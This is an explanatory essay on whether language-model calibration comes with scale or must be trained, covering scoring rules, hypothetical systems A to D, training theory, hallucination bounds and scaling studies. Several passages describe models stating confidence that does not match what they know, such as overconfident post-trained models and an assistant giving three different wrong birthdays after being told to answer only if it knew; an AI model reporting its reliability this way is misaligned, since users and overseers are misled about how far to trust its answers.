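# Is calibration a capability that comes with scale or a reporting disposition that training must instil?

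## What does it mean for an AI system to know how reliable it is, and to say so?

A language model that answers a question may also contain information about how likely the answer is to be right. Do models acquire this information and report it accurately just by getting larger, or do they have to be trained to report it? This matters when people or programs act on a model's answers, because a wrong answer does the most harm when nothing marks it as doubtful.

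The vocabulary comes largely from weather forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if rain falls on 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Glenn Brier published the best-known score for such forecasts in 1950. Machine-learning researchers later applied the same test to programs that sort images or texts into classes, and then to large language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Specialists now measure calibration routinely, but the companies that build the models mostly do not report it. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) examined the public reports on nine recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no measure of calibration. They offer this as an illustration rather than a full survey,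 and they name OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 as an exception.

Researchers use the word "calibration" for several properties, and a system can have one of them without the others. In the narrow sense, a system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well a system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of whether the stated probabilities are accurate. Self-knowledge is the information a system holds about how likely it is to be right, whether or not it reports that information. Faithful reporting means that the confidence a system states, or its choice to abstain, matches its self-knowledge.

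Here, a system "knows" that an answer is shaky if it contains that information in a form that some procedure can read out, which implies nothing about awareness. It can be unclear, though, whether the information is about the model or only about the question. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, and conceded that such a predictor might learn only how hard the question is in general. They then compared two models of roughly equal ability with different training data, and found that each predicted its own successes better than the other's. The effect was modest, but it suggests that part of the information is about the model itself.

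### Four systems with the same accuracy

Suppose four systems each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. System A cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and reports 70% confidence in every answer. System B can distinguish an easier half of the questions, where it is right 95% of the time, from a harder half, where it is right 45% of the time, and it reports those numbers as its confidence. System C has the same information as B but reports 99% on the easier half and 90% on the harder half. System D also has this information but reports 99% on every question. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank all four equally.

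The Brier score tells them apart. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome,

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and a system that always says 50% scores 0.25. For System A, each of the 70 right answers costs (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and each of the 30 wrong ones costs 0.7² = 0.49, which averages to 0.21. System B scores 0.1475, System C about 0.250 and System D 0.294.

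A little algebra shows what the score rewards. If an answer has a true chance q of being right and the system says p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The system's statement affects only the squared gap (p − q)², which is zero when p equals q. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that a system gets its best expected score by stating its true probability.

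In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use a two-part split that groups answers by the confidence attached to them. The calibration term is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and q, the share of the group that is right. The remainder, which they call the refinement term, is the average of q(1 − q), and it shrinks as the system's statements sort the answers into groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. System C says 99% where it is right 95% of the time (a squared gap of 0.0016) and 90% where it is right 45% of the time (0.2025), so its calibration term is 0.102. Its remainder is 0.1475, the same as B's. System D has a single gap of 29 points, so its calibration term is 0.084, and its remainder is 0.21, the same as A's.

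Two other measures appear throughout the literature. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

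| System | Confidence stated | Brier score | Calibration term | Refinement term | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% always | 0.210 | 0 | 0.210 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 95% or 45% | 0.1475 | 0 | 0.1475 | 0 | 0.80 |
| C | 99% or 90% | 0.250 | 0.102 | 0.1475 | 0.245 | 0.80 |
| D | 99% always | 0.294 | 0.084 | 0.210 | 0.290 | 0.50 |

System A is calibrated but uninformative. System C exaggerates its confidence but is still more confident on the half it gets right more often, so its statements carry more information than A's, even though its Brier score is worse. Anyone with a set of past answers already marked right or wrong could turn C into System B by reading its 99% as 95% and its 90% as 45%. This kind of correction from outside is called recalibration. It can do much less for System D, which always states the same confidence, because relabelling a constant only produces another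 constant, and the best one turns D into A. The listener might have wanted to pass the harder half to a human, but never learns what D knows about the two halves.

Each measure can mislead. A and B both have a perfect ECE of zero, and as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, a system can push its ECE towards zero just by stating its overall accuracy every time. ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. Suppose a system swaps B's two confidence levels, saying 45% on the half it gets right 95% of the time and 95% on the half it gets right 45% of the time. With all its answers in one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the ECE is zero, but with a separate bin for each half it is 0.5.

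The Brier score has a different weakness in that it depends heavily on accuracy. A system that is right on 95 questions out of 100 and states 95% confidence every time scores 0.0475, about a third of B's score, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish the five wrong answers from the rest. Ren and colleagues found the same effect across chat models tested on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the square root of the calibration term had a correlation of only 20.1%. A lower Brier score in a larger or newer model is therefore weak evidence that calibration has improved, because the model may only be getting more questions right.

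### Where a language model's confidence can be read

Systems A to D output only a percentage. A real language model's confidence can be measured in more than one place, and how developers build the model affects each of them.

Developers first train a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or an agent, using examples of instructions carried out well, human judgements about which of two answers is better (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), or rewards for completing tasks. The two stages can affect the model's confidence differently, because in text prediction the model is scored on the probability it gave to every token, whereas in much of post-training it is scored on the finished answer.

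The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to an answer. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities it gives to the letters A, B, C and D serve as its confidences. For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues had the model propose an answer and then judge whether it was true, and they took the probability on "True" as its confidence. Multiplying the token probabilities of a whole written answer measures belief less well, because the model spreads its probability over "Paris", "It's Paris" and all other wordings of the same answer.

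Sampling confidence avoids the problem of wording. A researcher asks the model the same question many times and measures the share of answers that agree in meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) used a second language model to reduce each reply to a short answer, so that all the Paris replies fell into one class. They then took the largest class's share of the replies as the confidence.

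A probe is a small predictor that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on its way to an output. Training requires a set of answers already marked right or wrong. The probe then estimates the probability that a new answer is correct, regardless of any confidence stated in the model's output.

Stated confidence is what the system expresses in its output, either as a number ("I am 80% sure") or in words. It includes hedging and refusing to answer, and it is the only indication of confidence that most users see. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a test of stated confidence measures both whether the model has registered its uncertainty internally and whether it expresses that uncertainty accurately. Researchers can't tell from a bad result which of the two went wrong.

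These readings can disagree within one model. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a probe with the stated confidence of a language model that forecasts events. The two were almost equal at separating right forecasts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the statements. But the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093 for the statements, and forecasts that the model put at 93% proved right only 70% of the time. This is a milder form of System C, since the order is sound but the high numbers are too high. The probe was fitted to answers already marked right or wrong, so part of its better calibration may come from that fitting, much as an outsider could correct C's numbers without finding anything new inside C. The probe did keep a smaller advantage on questions from two other sources.

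For the match between statement and self-knowledge, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, gave a formal measure:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give to an assertion, judging by its wording alone. Confidence is measured as the share of 20 further answers to the same question that do not contradict the assertion. Neither measure depends on whether the assertion is true.

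If we use the known chance of being right as a system's confidence, Systems A and B both score 1 on this measure, C scores 0.755 and D scores 0.71. A system with B's information that says 70% every time would have an ECE of zero and the same outputs as A. Its faithfulness would be only 0.75, because on every question its stated confidence would be 25 points away from its known chance of being right. Calibrated statements can therefore be unfaithful. A system can also be faithful but poorly calibrated if it has poor information about itself and reports it exactly.

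D's 0.71 seems high for a system that never varies its tone. D is often confident, so a decisive tone is often nearly correct. Yona and colleagues corrected for this by giving equal weight to every level of confidence, as does *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026). After the correction, a model that always answers decisively scores 0.5. The five models Yona and colleagues tested, from OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini families of the time, scored between 0.52 and 0.57 under an ordinary prompt. Much like System D, none of them expressed any doubt, even when their repeated answers contradicted one another. Those models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

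The measure also assumes that agreement among samples shows what the model "really" believes. A model that gives the same false date twenty times out of twenty counts as fully confident, and its flat assertion of that date counts as faithful, even if a probe would detect signs of doubt. Most work on calibration avoids this difficulty because, as *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) observes, it tests whether confidence tracks correctness and leaves aside whether confidence reflects the model's internal beliefs.

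### What a system can do and what it tends to do

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The quotation marks warn against reading much agency into the word. On their account, a model can have an ability and still fail a test of it. A different prompt or sampling method often brings out a skill that an earlier test missed, so one poor result does not show that the skill is absent.

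Their other condition is that success must not be a coincidence, and it seems doubtful that System A meets it. Suppose A is as accurate as B on each kind of question, and both systems get a new set of ten easier questions and ninety harder ones. Each now gets 50 right. A's stated confidence is still 70%, which is 20 points too high, while B's two numbers remain correct. A's perfect calibration on the first set depended as much on the questions as on A, so it would be odd to treat it as evidence of an ability.

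A disposition is what a system tends to do. Psychologists who study AI usually say "propensity", and Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, draw the contrast with capability in just these terms. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, add a mathematical difference. In the standard model of test performance, more ability always raises the chance of success. For a propensity they multiply two S-shaped curves,

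P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

where θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band that suits the task, a sets how sharply success falls off at the edges, and σ is the logistic function. Success is likely inside the band and falls away on both sides.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured four tendencies, using easy test questions so that a wrong choice would reflect the tendency being tested and not a lack of skill. One of the four is ultracrepidarianism, the habit of answering beyond what one knows, whose opposite is excessive prudence. A system can err in similar ways when it reports its confidence, either by bluffing or by hedging on answers it has every reason to give firmly.

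On most tasks, the gap between having a capability and showing it is small. A model that can solve an equation usually does so when asked, because training rewarded the solution itself. Confidence is different because a model's information about its reliability is separate from what it says about its reliability, and training can reward a confident tone regardless of that information. B, C and D have the same self-knowledge and differ only in what they say. A system's reporting disposition is its stable tendency to report faithfully, or not, across situations, so a single accurate statement is not enough to establish one.

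The two-way division leaves an awkward case. If some prompt gets System D to say 45% on its harder half, then D could report faithfully all along but tended not to. If no prompt does, and only a probe can extract the information, D has the self-knowledge but arguably lacks the ability to put it into words. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of the small open model Gemma 3 4B, interprets the existing evidence as pointing to a case of this sort. It calls this a readout failure, meaning that the signal exists but the process that generates text does not pass it on. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) investigates why this signal and the model's stated confidence diverge. Prompting did not settle whether the 2024 models could report faithfully. When Yona and colleagues told them to hedge where they were uncertain, the best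 score rose to 0.70, but the hedges still matched the models' confidence only weakly.

Researchers have offered three explanations for where accurate confidence comes from, each based mainly on a different way of measuring confidence. The first is that calibration comes with scale. Kadavath and colleagues measured answer probabilities and found that calibration improved with model size. The second is that it comes from the training objective. Nakkiran and colleagues, who worked with samples, argue that a base model that is 70% confident but right 60% of the time could predict text better by lowering its confidence, so training should remove the gap even if nobody is trying to improve calibration. The third is that models must be taught to report their confidence accurately, because a model may have good information about its reliability but not state it until training rewards it for doing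 so. Yona and colleagues, who studied models' written answers, called for better alignment techniques for this reason.

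## Why does training on text produce calibrated probabilities?

A base model learns from a single score, the log loss. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that follows. Probabilities that are too high or too low raise the average loss, even though nobody asks the model how confident it is or marks its answers right or wrong.

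Suppose that something happens with probability q and the model gives it probability p. The expected loss is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

which is lowest when p equals q, so log loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. A model that gives 70% to things that happen 60% of the time has an expected loss of about 0.696 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Giving 60% instead would bring the loss down to 0.673. Training changes the network's weights in small steps that lower the loss, so it pushes the model from 70% towards 60%. The saving shrinks quickly as the gap closes. A model that gives 61% loses only about 0.0002 nats, roughly a hundredth of what 70% costs, so log loss does little to remove the last point or two of miscalibration.

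This shows that the true probabilities would get the best score, but no language model has them, and a model could fall short of them in a way that leaves it miscalibrated. A full explanation also has to show why an imperfect model should be calibrated.

### Miscalibration as a slope in the loss

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an argument that does not require the model to be nearly perfect. Let A be the set of texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. The model gives these texts a total probability of p̂(A), and they make up a share p(A) of real text. The gap δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)| is a simple measure of miscalibration.

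Now multiply the model's probability for every text in A by a factor s, and rescale all the probabilities so that they still add up to one. Apart from a constant, the loss becomes

L(s) = ln(s·p̂(A) + 1 − p̂(A)) − p(A) ln s

At s = 1, which leaves the model unchanged, the slope of this function is p̂(A) − p(A), so its size is δ. If the model gives A a probability of 70% and the probability in real text is 60%, the slope is 0.1, and lowering s reduces the loss until s is about 0.64, where the model gives A 60%. If no small change can lower the model's loss, the slope must be zero, and so must δ. This requires only that the network be flexible enough to approximate the rescaling.

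A δ of zero is a weak guarantee of calibration, though. δ compares totals at one threshold, whereas ECE compares confidence and accuracy across the whole range. Kalai and colleagues note that a model with no knowledge of language, which gives every string the same probability, also has a δ of zero.

### Calibration as having no easy improvement left

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, proved a more general result about predictors that give a probability to a yes-or-no outcome. A relabelling replaces each probability with another based only on its value (every 70% becomes 60%, say). A predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling lowers its expected loss. If outcomes given 70% happen 70% of the time, no other number would score better, because the loss is proper, but if they happen 60% of the time, 60% would score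 better.

System C from the previous section fails this test, because relabelling its two confidence levels turns it into System B. System A, which always assigns 70% confidence, passes. It is a much worse predictor than B, but relabelling can't improve it.

Real networks are never perfectly calibrated, and they can't carry out every conceivable relabelling, so Błasiok and colleagues also proved an approximate version. They allow only smooth relabellings, in which nearby probabilities receive similar adjustments, and call the most squared loss that one of these could save the post-processing gap. They measure miscalibration by the smooth calibration error, smCE, which is the largest average value of (y − p)·η(p) over all smooth functions η with values between −1 and 1. Here p is the prediction and y is 1 or 0 according to the outcome. The two quantities bound each other:

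smCE² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2·smCE

For example, if no smooth relabelling could reduce the loss by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. A similar pair of bounds holds for log loss.

Minimising a proper loss does not always produce calibration. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample using logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve that turns a measurement into a probability. In their example, two classes are equally common, with measurements spread evenly from −3 to 1 in one class and from −1 to 3 in the other. Between −1 and 1, an item is equally likely to belong to either class, so the right probability is 50% throughout. The fitted curve rises steadily across this range, so its probabilities are too low on the left and too high on the right. Flattening the curve in the middle would lower the loss, but logistic regression can only shift and stretch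 its curve. A deep network has more freedom because a few extra layers can compute a relabelling.

Whether training finds these improvements is less certain. Błasiok and colleagues proved that it would if it minimised the loss plus a penalty for complexity, provided that a relabelling adds only a little complexity. They conjecture that the procedure developers use in practice would also find such simple improvements, but they call this conjecture informal and speculative. The improvements must also hold on new text, because a model can reach a low loss on its training data by memorising it. Many language models are trained on their text only once, so their losses on training text and new text stay close, whereas an earlier generation of image classifiers fitted small datasets exactly and were poorly calibrated.

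### From tokens to meanings

A language model outputs token probabilities, and calibration at that level can mean very little. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) give the example of trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two. These models are naturally calibrated token by token but mostly write gibberish. Token calibration is useful for the letters of a multiple-choice question, but on an open question it is not obvious why the total probability of all the replies that mean "Canberra" should match how often such answers are correct.

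Nakkiran and colleagues try to explain why training on text often produces calibrated probabilities. As in their measure of sampling confidence, they group replies with the same meaning into one class and take the total probability of the most probable class, the top class, as the model's confidence. They prove that the model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when its log loss cannot be lowered by scaling the probability of all replies in the top class up or down by a factor that depends only on the model's confidence. This rescaling is much like the one Kalai and colleagues used, but applied to replies that share a meaning.

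The theorem holds for any way of sorting replies, even by length, so it can't by itself explain why models should be calibrated about meanings in particular. Calibration about meanings depends on which of these corrections a network can easily learn, and the difficulty is that a language model has to make the correction one token at a time.

Suppose that the model puts 70% on "Canberra", and that on questions where it is this confident it is right 60% of the time. It should lower the total for all Canberra replies to 60%. If the first token is "Canberra", the answer is settled, and the probability of that token should fall by a factor of 6/7. A first token of "Sydney" settles the answer the other way, and its probability should rise by a factor of 4/3. But "It's" leaves the answer as open as before, so its probability should stay the same, and the correction has to come at the next token.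 In general, the right factor for the first token is

(1 − g + s·g) / (1 − g₀ + s·g₀)

where g₀ is the chance, before the model writes anything, that its reply will end up in the top class, g is that chance after the token, and s is the factor for the whole class (0.64 here). Later tokens follow the same pattern. To make the correction, then, the network needs to be able to predict its own answer while it is still writing, and even before it starts. It doesn't need to know whether the answer is right.

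Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a small circuit could make the correction if it had these chances as inputs. From this they derive the testable condition that a base model should be calibrated about meanings, on questions like those in its training data, if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. They state that the equivalence between calibration and the absence of such improvements is a theorem, but that they are assuming training leaves no easily learned improvement unused, which has been proved only in a weaker form. The circuit result shows that a small correction exists, but not that training would find it.

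### What the experiments found

The theory predicts calibration for base models that answer directly. The prediction doesn't cover models trained on preferences or rewards, because the equivalence depends on log loss. It also doesn't cover models that reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought reasoning), because a model that works out a hard sum in writing usually can't predict the result before it starts.

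Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on up to 10,000 questions from each of four sets: grade-school word problems (GSM8K), mostly competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA), and factual questions that were hard for OpenAI's older models (SimpleQA). They asked for answers as a word or phrase, as a full sentence, or, for the mathematics only, after written reasoning. Each prompt included five worked examples in the required style. They measured sampling confidence on each question from 50 replies drawn from the model's unaltered probabilities. They then used a smoothed version of ECE to compare this confidence with how often the most common answer was right.

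The paper ran over 650 experiments, each combining a model, a style and a question set. The models had from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The paper's text lists Gemini, Google's commercial family, among the models tested, but the only Google models in its detailed list are the open Gemma models. The others are from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, plus one Phi model. The results therefore cover open models, the largest of which is well below the size of the leading commercial systems.

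| Model and style of answer | Does the theory predict calibration? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base, word or sentence | Yes | Nearly all well calibrated |
| Base, step-by-step reasoning | No | Underconfident on mathematics |
| Post-trained, word or sentence | No | Many miscalibrated, mostly overconfident |
| Post-trained, step-by-step reasoning | No | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

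The theory allows any result in the last three rows, so only the first row could have refuted it. But the first row is a demanding test, because it covers many models and all four question sets, and the models' training did not aim at this kind of calibration. Whether the model answered in a word or a sentence made no consistent difference, as expected if calibration depends on the meaning of an answer rather than its wording.

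Size made little difference either. Even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. Across all the base models that answered directly, Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between calibration error and accuracy, which they used as a stand-in for scale. This counts against the idea that calibration comes with scale, at least for sampling confidence. A small model gets more answers wrong, but its replies also differ from one another more often, so its confidence can fall along with its accuracy.

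One study compared three models from the same lineage to find which part of post-training harms calibration. The first was the base model, Mistral 7B. The second had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers and still uses log loss. The third had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other and does not use a proper loss. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised models were better calibrated. This is the most direct evidence that the training objective matters, because the models share an architecture and a starting point. However, it covers only one lineage, and DPO also brought in new data.

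Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the loss of calibration to reinforcement learning in the abstract of their November 2025 version, and to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general in the abstract of their version for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Neither wording quite fits the Mistral comparison. DPO trains directly on pairs of answers, without the reward model and sampling loop of ordinary reinforcement learning, and supervised fine-tuning, which is also a form of instruction tuning, harmed calibration much less.

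With step-by-step reasoning, the base models erred towards too little confidence. On GSM8K the most common final answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the 50 replies. Suppose that share is 60%. This is far too low as a confidence in the most common answer, but it is accurate as the probability that a single reply is right, since 60% of the replies give the right answer. The miscalibration is therefore in the confidence assigned to the most common answer, not to a single reply. The subject matter was not the cause, because the same base models were calibrated on the same mathematics when they had to answer immediately.

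Nakkiran and colleagues separately tested the condition about predicting one's own answers. They took five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and added a low-rank adapter to each, a small set of extra weights that can be trained while the original network stays fixed. They trained the adapter to produce, directly from a GSM8K question, the same spread of final answers that the original model gave over 50 replies. When the original model reasoned step by step, the adapted model had to predict the final answers without writing out the reasoning. The training used the model's own answers without checking whether they were correct.

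They then measured how far the adapter's predictions were from the model's actual spread of answers on 2,000 questions kept out of training. The models that were easy to predict were also well calibrated. The adapter predicted poorly when models reasoned step by step and when the smallest model answered in sentences. The smallest model's sentence answers also had a high calibration error, which breaks the pattern of good calibration at every size but fits the theory. The test was small, covering 15 combinations of model and style from one model family on one set of questions, and much of the pattern comes from the contrast between reasoning and direct answers. It shows a correlation and can't show that poor prediction caused the poor calibration.

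The theory is also limited to questions that resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, because a model that has learned what people write may confidently repeat a popular mistake. To be calibrated on several kinds of question separately, and not just on average, a model must be able to tell them apart, which is easy for trivia and mathematics but may be hard for finer distinctions. Finally, the experiments measured sampling confidence. They left open whether a model's stated confidence would also be calibrated, since a base model can sample answers in the right proportions without ever writing that it is unsure.

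### Why a calibrated base model still writes falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala proved that a well-calibrated model will sometimes make up certain kinds of fact. They use a version of calibration suited to writing, in which the statements a model generates with a given probability should appear in real text with that average frequency.

Take birthdays, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. Many people's birthdays appear in the training text only once, and many others never appear. A statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good links the two: if 20% of the birthday statements in a large sample appear exactly once, then about 20% of the birthday statements in further text will be new. A model that writes about birthdays the way real text does will also produce new ones at about this rate, and it has no basis for getting them right. Kalai and Vempala's bound is therefore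 roughly

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts that appear once − miscalibration

with some further terms that are small for large training sets. It holds even if the training text contains no errors.

Kalai and colleagues extended this to models that answer prompts and can reply "I don't know". The option doesn't remove the problem, because a calibrated base model writes "I don't know" only as often as the text it learned from does, and an obituary gives a date. They also generalised the argument to other kinds of error. Any language model can serve as a test of whether a statement is valid, if we accept the statements to which it gives more than a threshold probability. Suppose we try this test on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. Then

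error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the test) − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ

where δ is the same gap that appeared above as the slope of the loss. For facts with no pattern, the test does little better than guessing, and there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. A model that made no errors on such facts would need a large δ, so a simple rescaling would lower its loss, and further training on text would push it back towards making errors.

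The bound does not rule out getting arithmetic right, since a model can learn its rules, or getting facts right when they appear many times. Kalai and Vempala note that the titles of published articles usually appear in several places, so a model has no statistical reason to invent them, although models often have. A system can also avoid errors entirely if it stops imitating text. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and attribute those that persist in finished assistants largely to tests that reward guessing.

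A model cannot avoid these errors just by being miscalibrated, as Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation*. They define innovation as the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, a calibrated model must innovate if many facts remain unseen, and a model that innovates will, with high probability, produce falsehoods whether or not it is calibrated. More training data does not remove the problem as long as the model keeps innovating. Miscalibration therefore helps only if it keeps the model closer to what it has already seen. The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for facts that a model can work out for itself.

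Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the trade-off by experiment. They trained simple word-pair models on facts about films and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about zero to about 50%. They then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating as little as 5% of the training data, which makes a model overconfident about the repeated facts. This cut false statements by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations. They also experimented with language models fine-tuned on short biographies, but all their experiments were far below the scale at which developers train base models.

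These falsehoods are compatible with the good calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues measured. If a base model has no information about someone's birthday, its replies should scatter over many dates. The most common date then gets only a small share of 50 replies, and that low confidence is accurate. But someone who asks only once sees a single date with no sign of doubt. Post-trained models can behave the same way. Kalai and colleagues asked the assistant DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

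## What improves as models get larger?

When developers release a larger language model, they have usually changed the training text and the post-training too, so isolating the effect of size requires a series of models that differ in little else. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had four such base models in 2022, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, each trained on 850 billion tokens. Their results are the main support for the idea that calibration comes with scale. The models are now old and small, but the experiments are still useful because the researchers measured several things separately and found that size did not affect all of them in the same way.

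### Calibration on lettered answers

The best-known result concerns multiple-choice questions. Kadavath and colleagues treated the probability a model gave each option letter as its confidence in that option. They tested models on MMLU, TruthfulQA, logic puzzles (LogiQA), questions about long passages (QuALITY) and BIG Bench, a collaborative collection of many tasks. The ECE fell as the models grew in almost all cases. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated even on the logic puzzles, which were difficult for it. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt lowered the error further.

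The result depended on the format of the question. Calibration was worse when the model had to write out the text of an option instead of its letter. It was also much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". That change also sharply reduced accuracy on MMLU, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. Giving twenty worked examples did not correct this.

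Kadavath and colleagues point out that a model given several concrete options only has to compare them. With "none of the above", it has to judge whether each option is right on its own, which is closer to what self-knowledge requires. Failing with that option does not prove that the model couldn't make such judgements. When the researchers gave the largest model one proposed answer and asked whether it was true or false, it was well calibrated, except for overconfidence near 0% and 100%. It may have had the relevant information but failed to use it in an unfamiliar format.

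Ren and colleagues looked for the same trend across 27 base models and 26 chat models from many developers. They compared each model's accuracy on MMLU with its Brier score and its root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, two measures that researchers use for calibration. The RMS calibration error is the square root of the calibration term in the Brier score. They generally scored measures so that a positive correlation means that more capable models score better.

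| Models | Correlation of accuracy with RMS calibration error | Correlation of accuracy with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.5% | 98.6% |
| Chat | 20.1% | 95.5% |

Accuracy is a reasonable stand-in for scale here because, among the base models, general capability had a 96.5% correlation with training compute. Ren and colleagues treat any correlation below 40% as low, and they report similar results on other question sets. They also found the same split in 44 image classifiers, where the correlations were 15.2% for calibration error and 98.5% for the Brier score. A reader could therefore conclude from the Brier score that calibration improves almost in step with capability, and from the calibration error of the same models that the two have little or no connection.

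The Brier score's refinement term explains this. If a is the model's overall accuracy, and q is again the share of right answers in a group with the same confidence, the refinement term splits in two:

Brier score = calibration term + a(1 − a) − Var(q)

The middle term, a(1 − a), depends only on accuracy. Var(q) is the variance of the success rate across the groups, and it grows as the model's confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. For System B in the first section, a(1 − a) is 0.21 and Var(q) is 0.0625, so the refinement term is 0.21 − 0.0625 = 0.1475.

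Suppose each of three models gives all its answers the same confidence, 10 points above its accuracy. That confidence doesn't separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones, so Var(q) is zero for all three.

| Accuracy | Confidence stated | Calibration term | a(1 − a) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 70% | 80% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

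The Brier score falls by more than half from the first model to the last, although neither calibration nor discrimination improves. Ren and colleagues explain their near-perfect correlations in essentially this way, and recommend using the RMS error to compare models.

This does not fully reconcile them with Kadavath and colleagues, who found their multiple-choice trend in the ECE, which measures only calibration. More likely, the results differ because Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated within one series, trained in one way, while the other study compared models from many developers, whose differences in training seem to matter enough to hide any such trend. Part of the improvement within the series may have come from larger models handling the test format better, since lettered options and worked examples also reduced the error. Nakkiran and colleagues,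 who used sampling confidence and gave every model five worked examples, found no effect of size in base models.

Across the tasks in BIG Bench, Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between a model's accuracy and its calibration, which is another reason not to treat the two as the same thing.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Discrimination is more consistently related to capability. Kadavath and colleagues tested it on open questions using P(True), the probability that a model gave to "True" when it judged its own answer. The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, word problems (GSM8K), story completion (LAMBADA) and writing short programs.

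In almost all cases, larger models were better at judging whether their own answers were correct. When the largest model put the probability that its answer was true, P(True), above 50%, that answer was far more likely to be correct than its answers in general, and this difference grew with model size. The researchers infer that the ability to check an answer improved faster than the ability to produce one.

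The improvement is more impressive than it looks, because models' answers get harder to check as the models improve. Models of every size found small models' answers easier to judge than large models' answers, presumably because small models make more obvious mistakes. On the programming task, the Brier score was misleading because the smallest models' programs nearly always failed, so a model could get a good score just by calling them all false. The score therefore did not improve with size, even though the larger models had a harder job.

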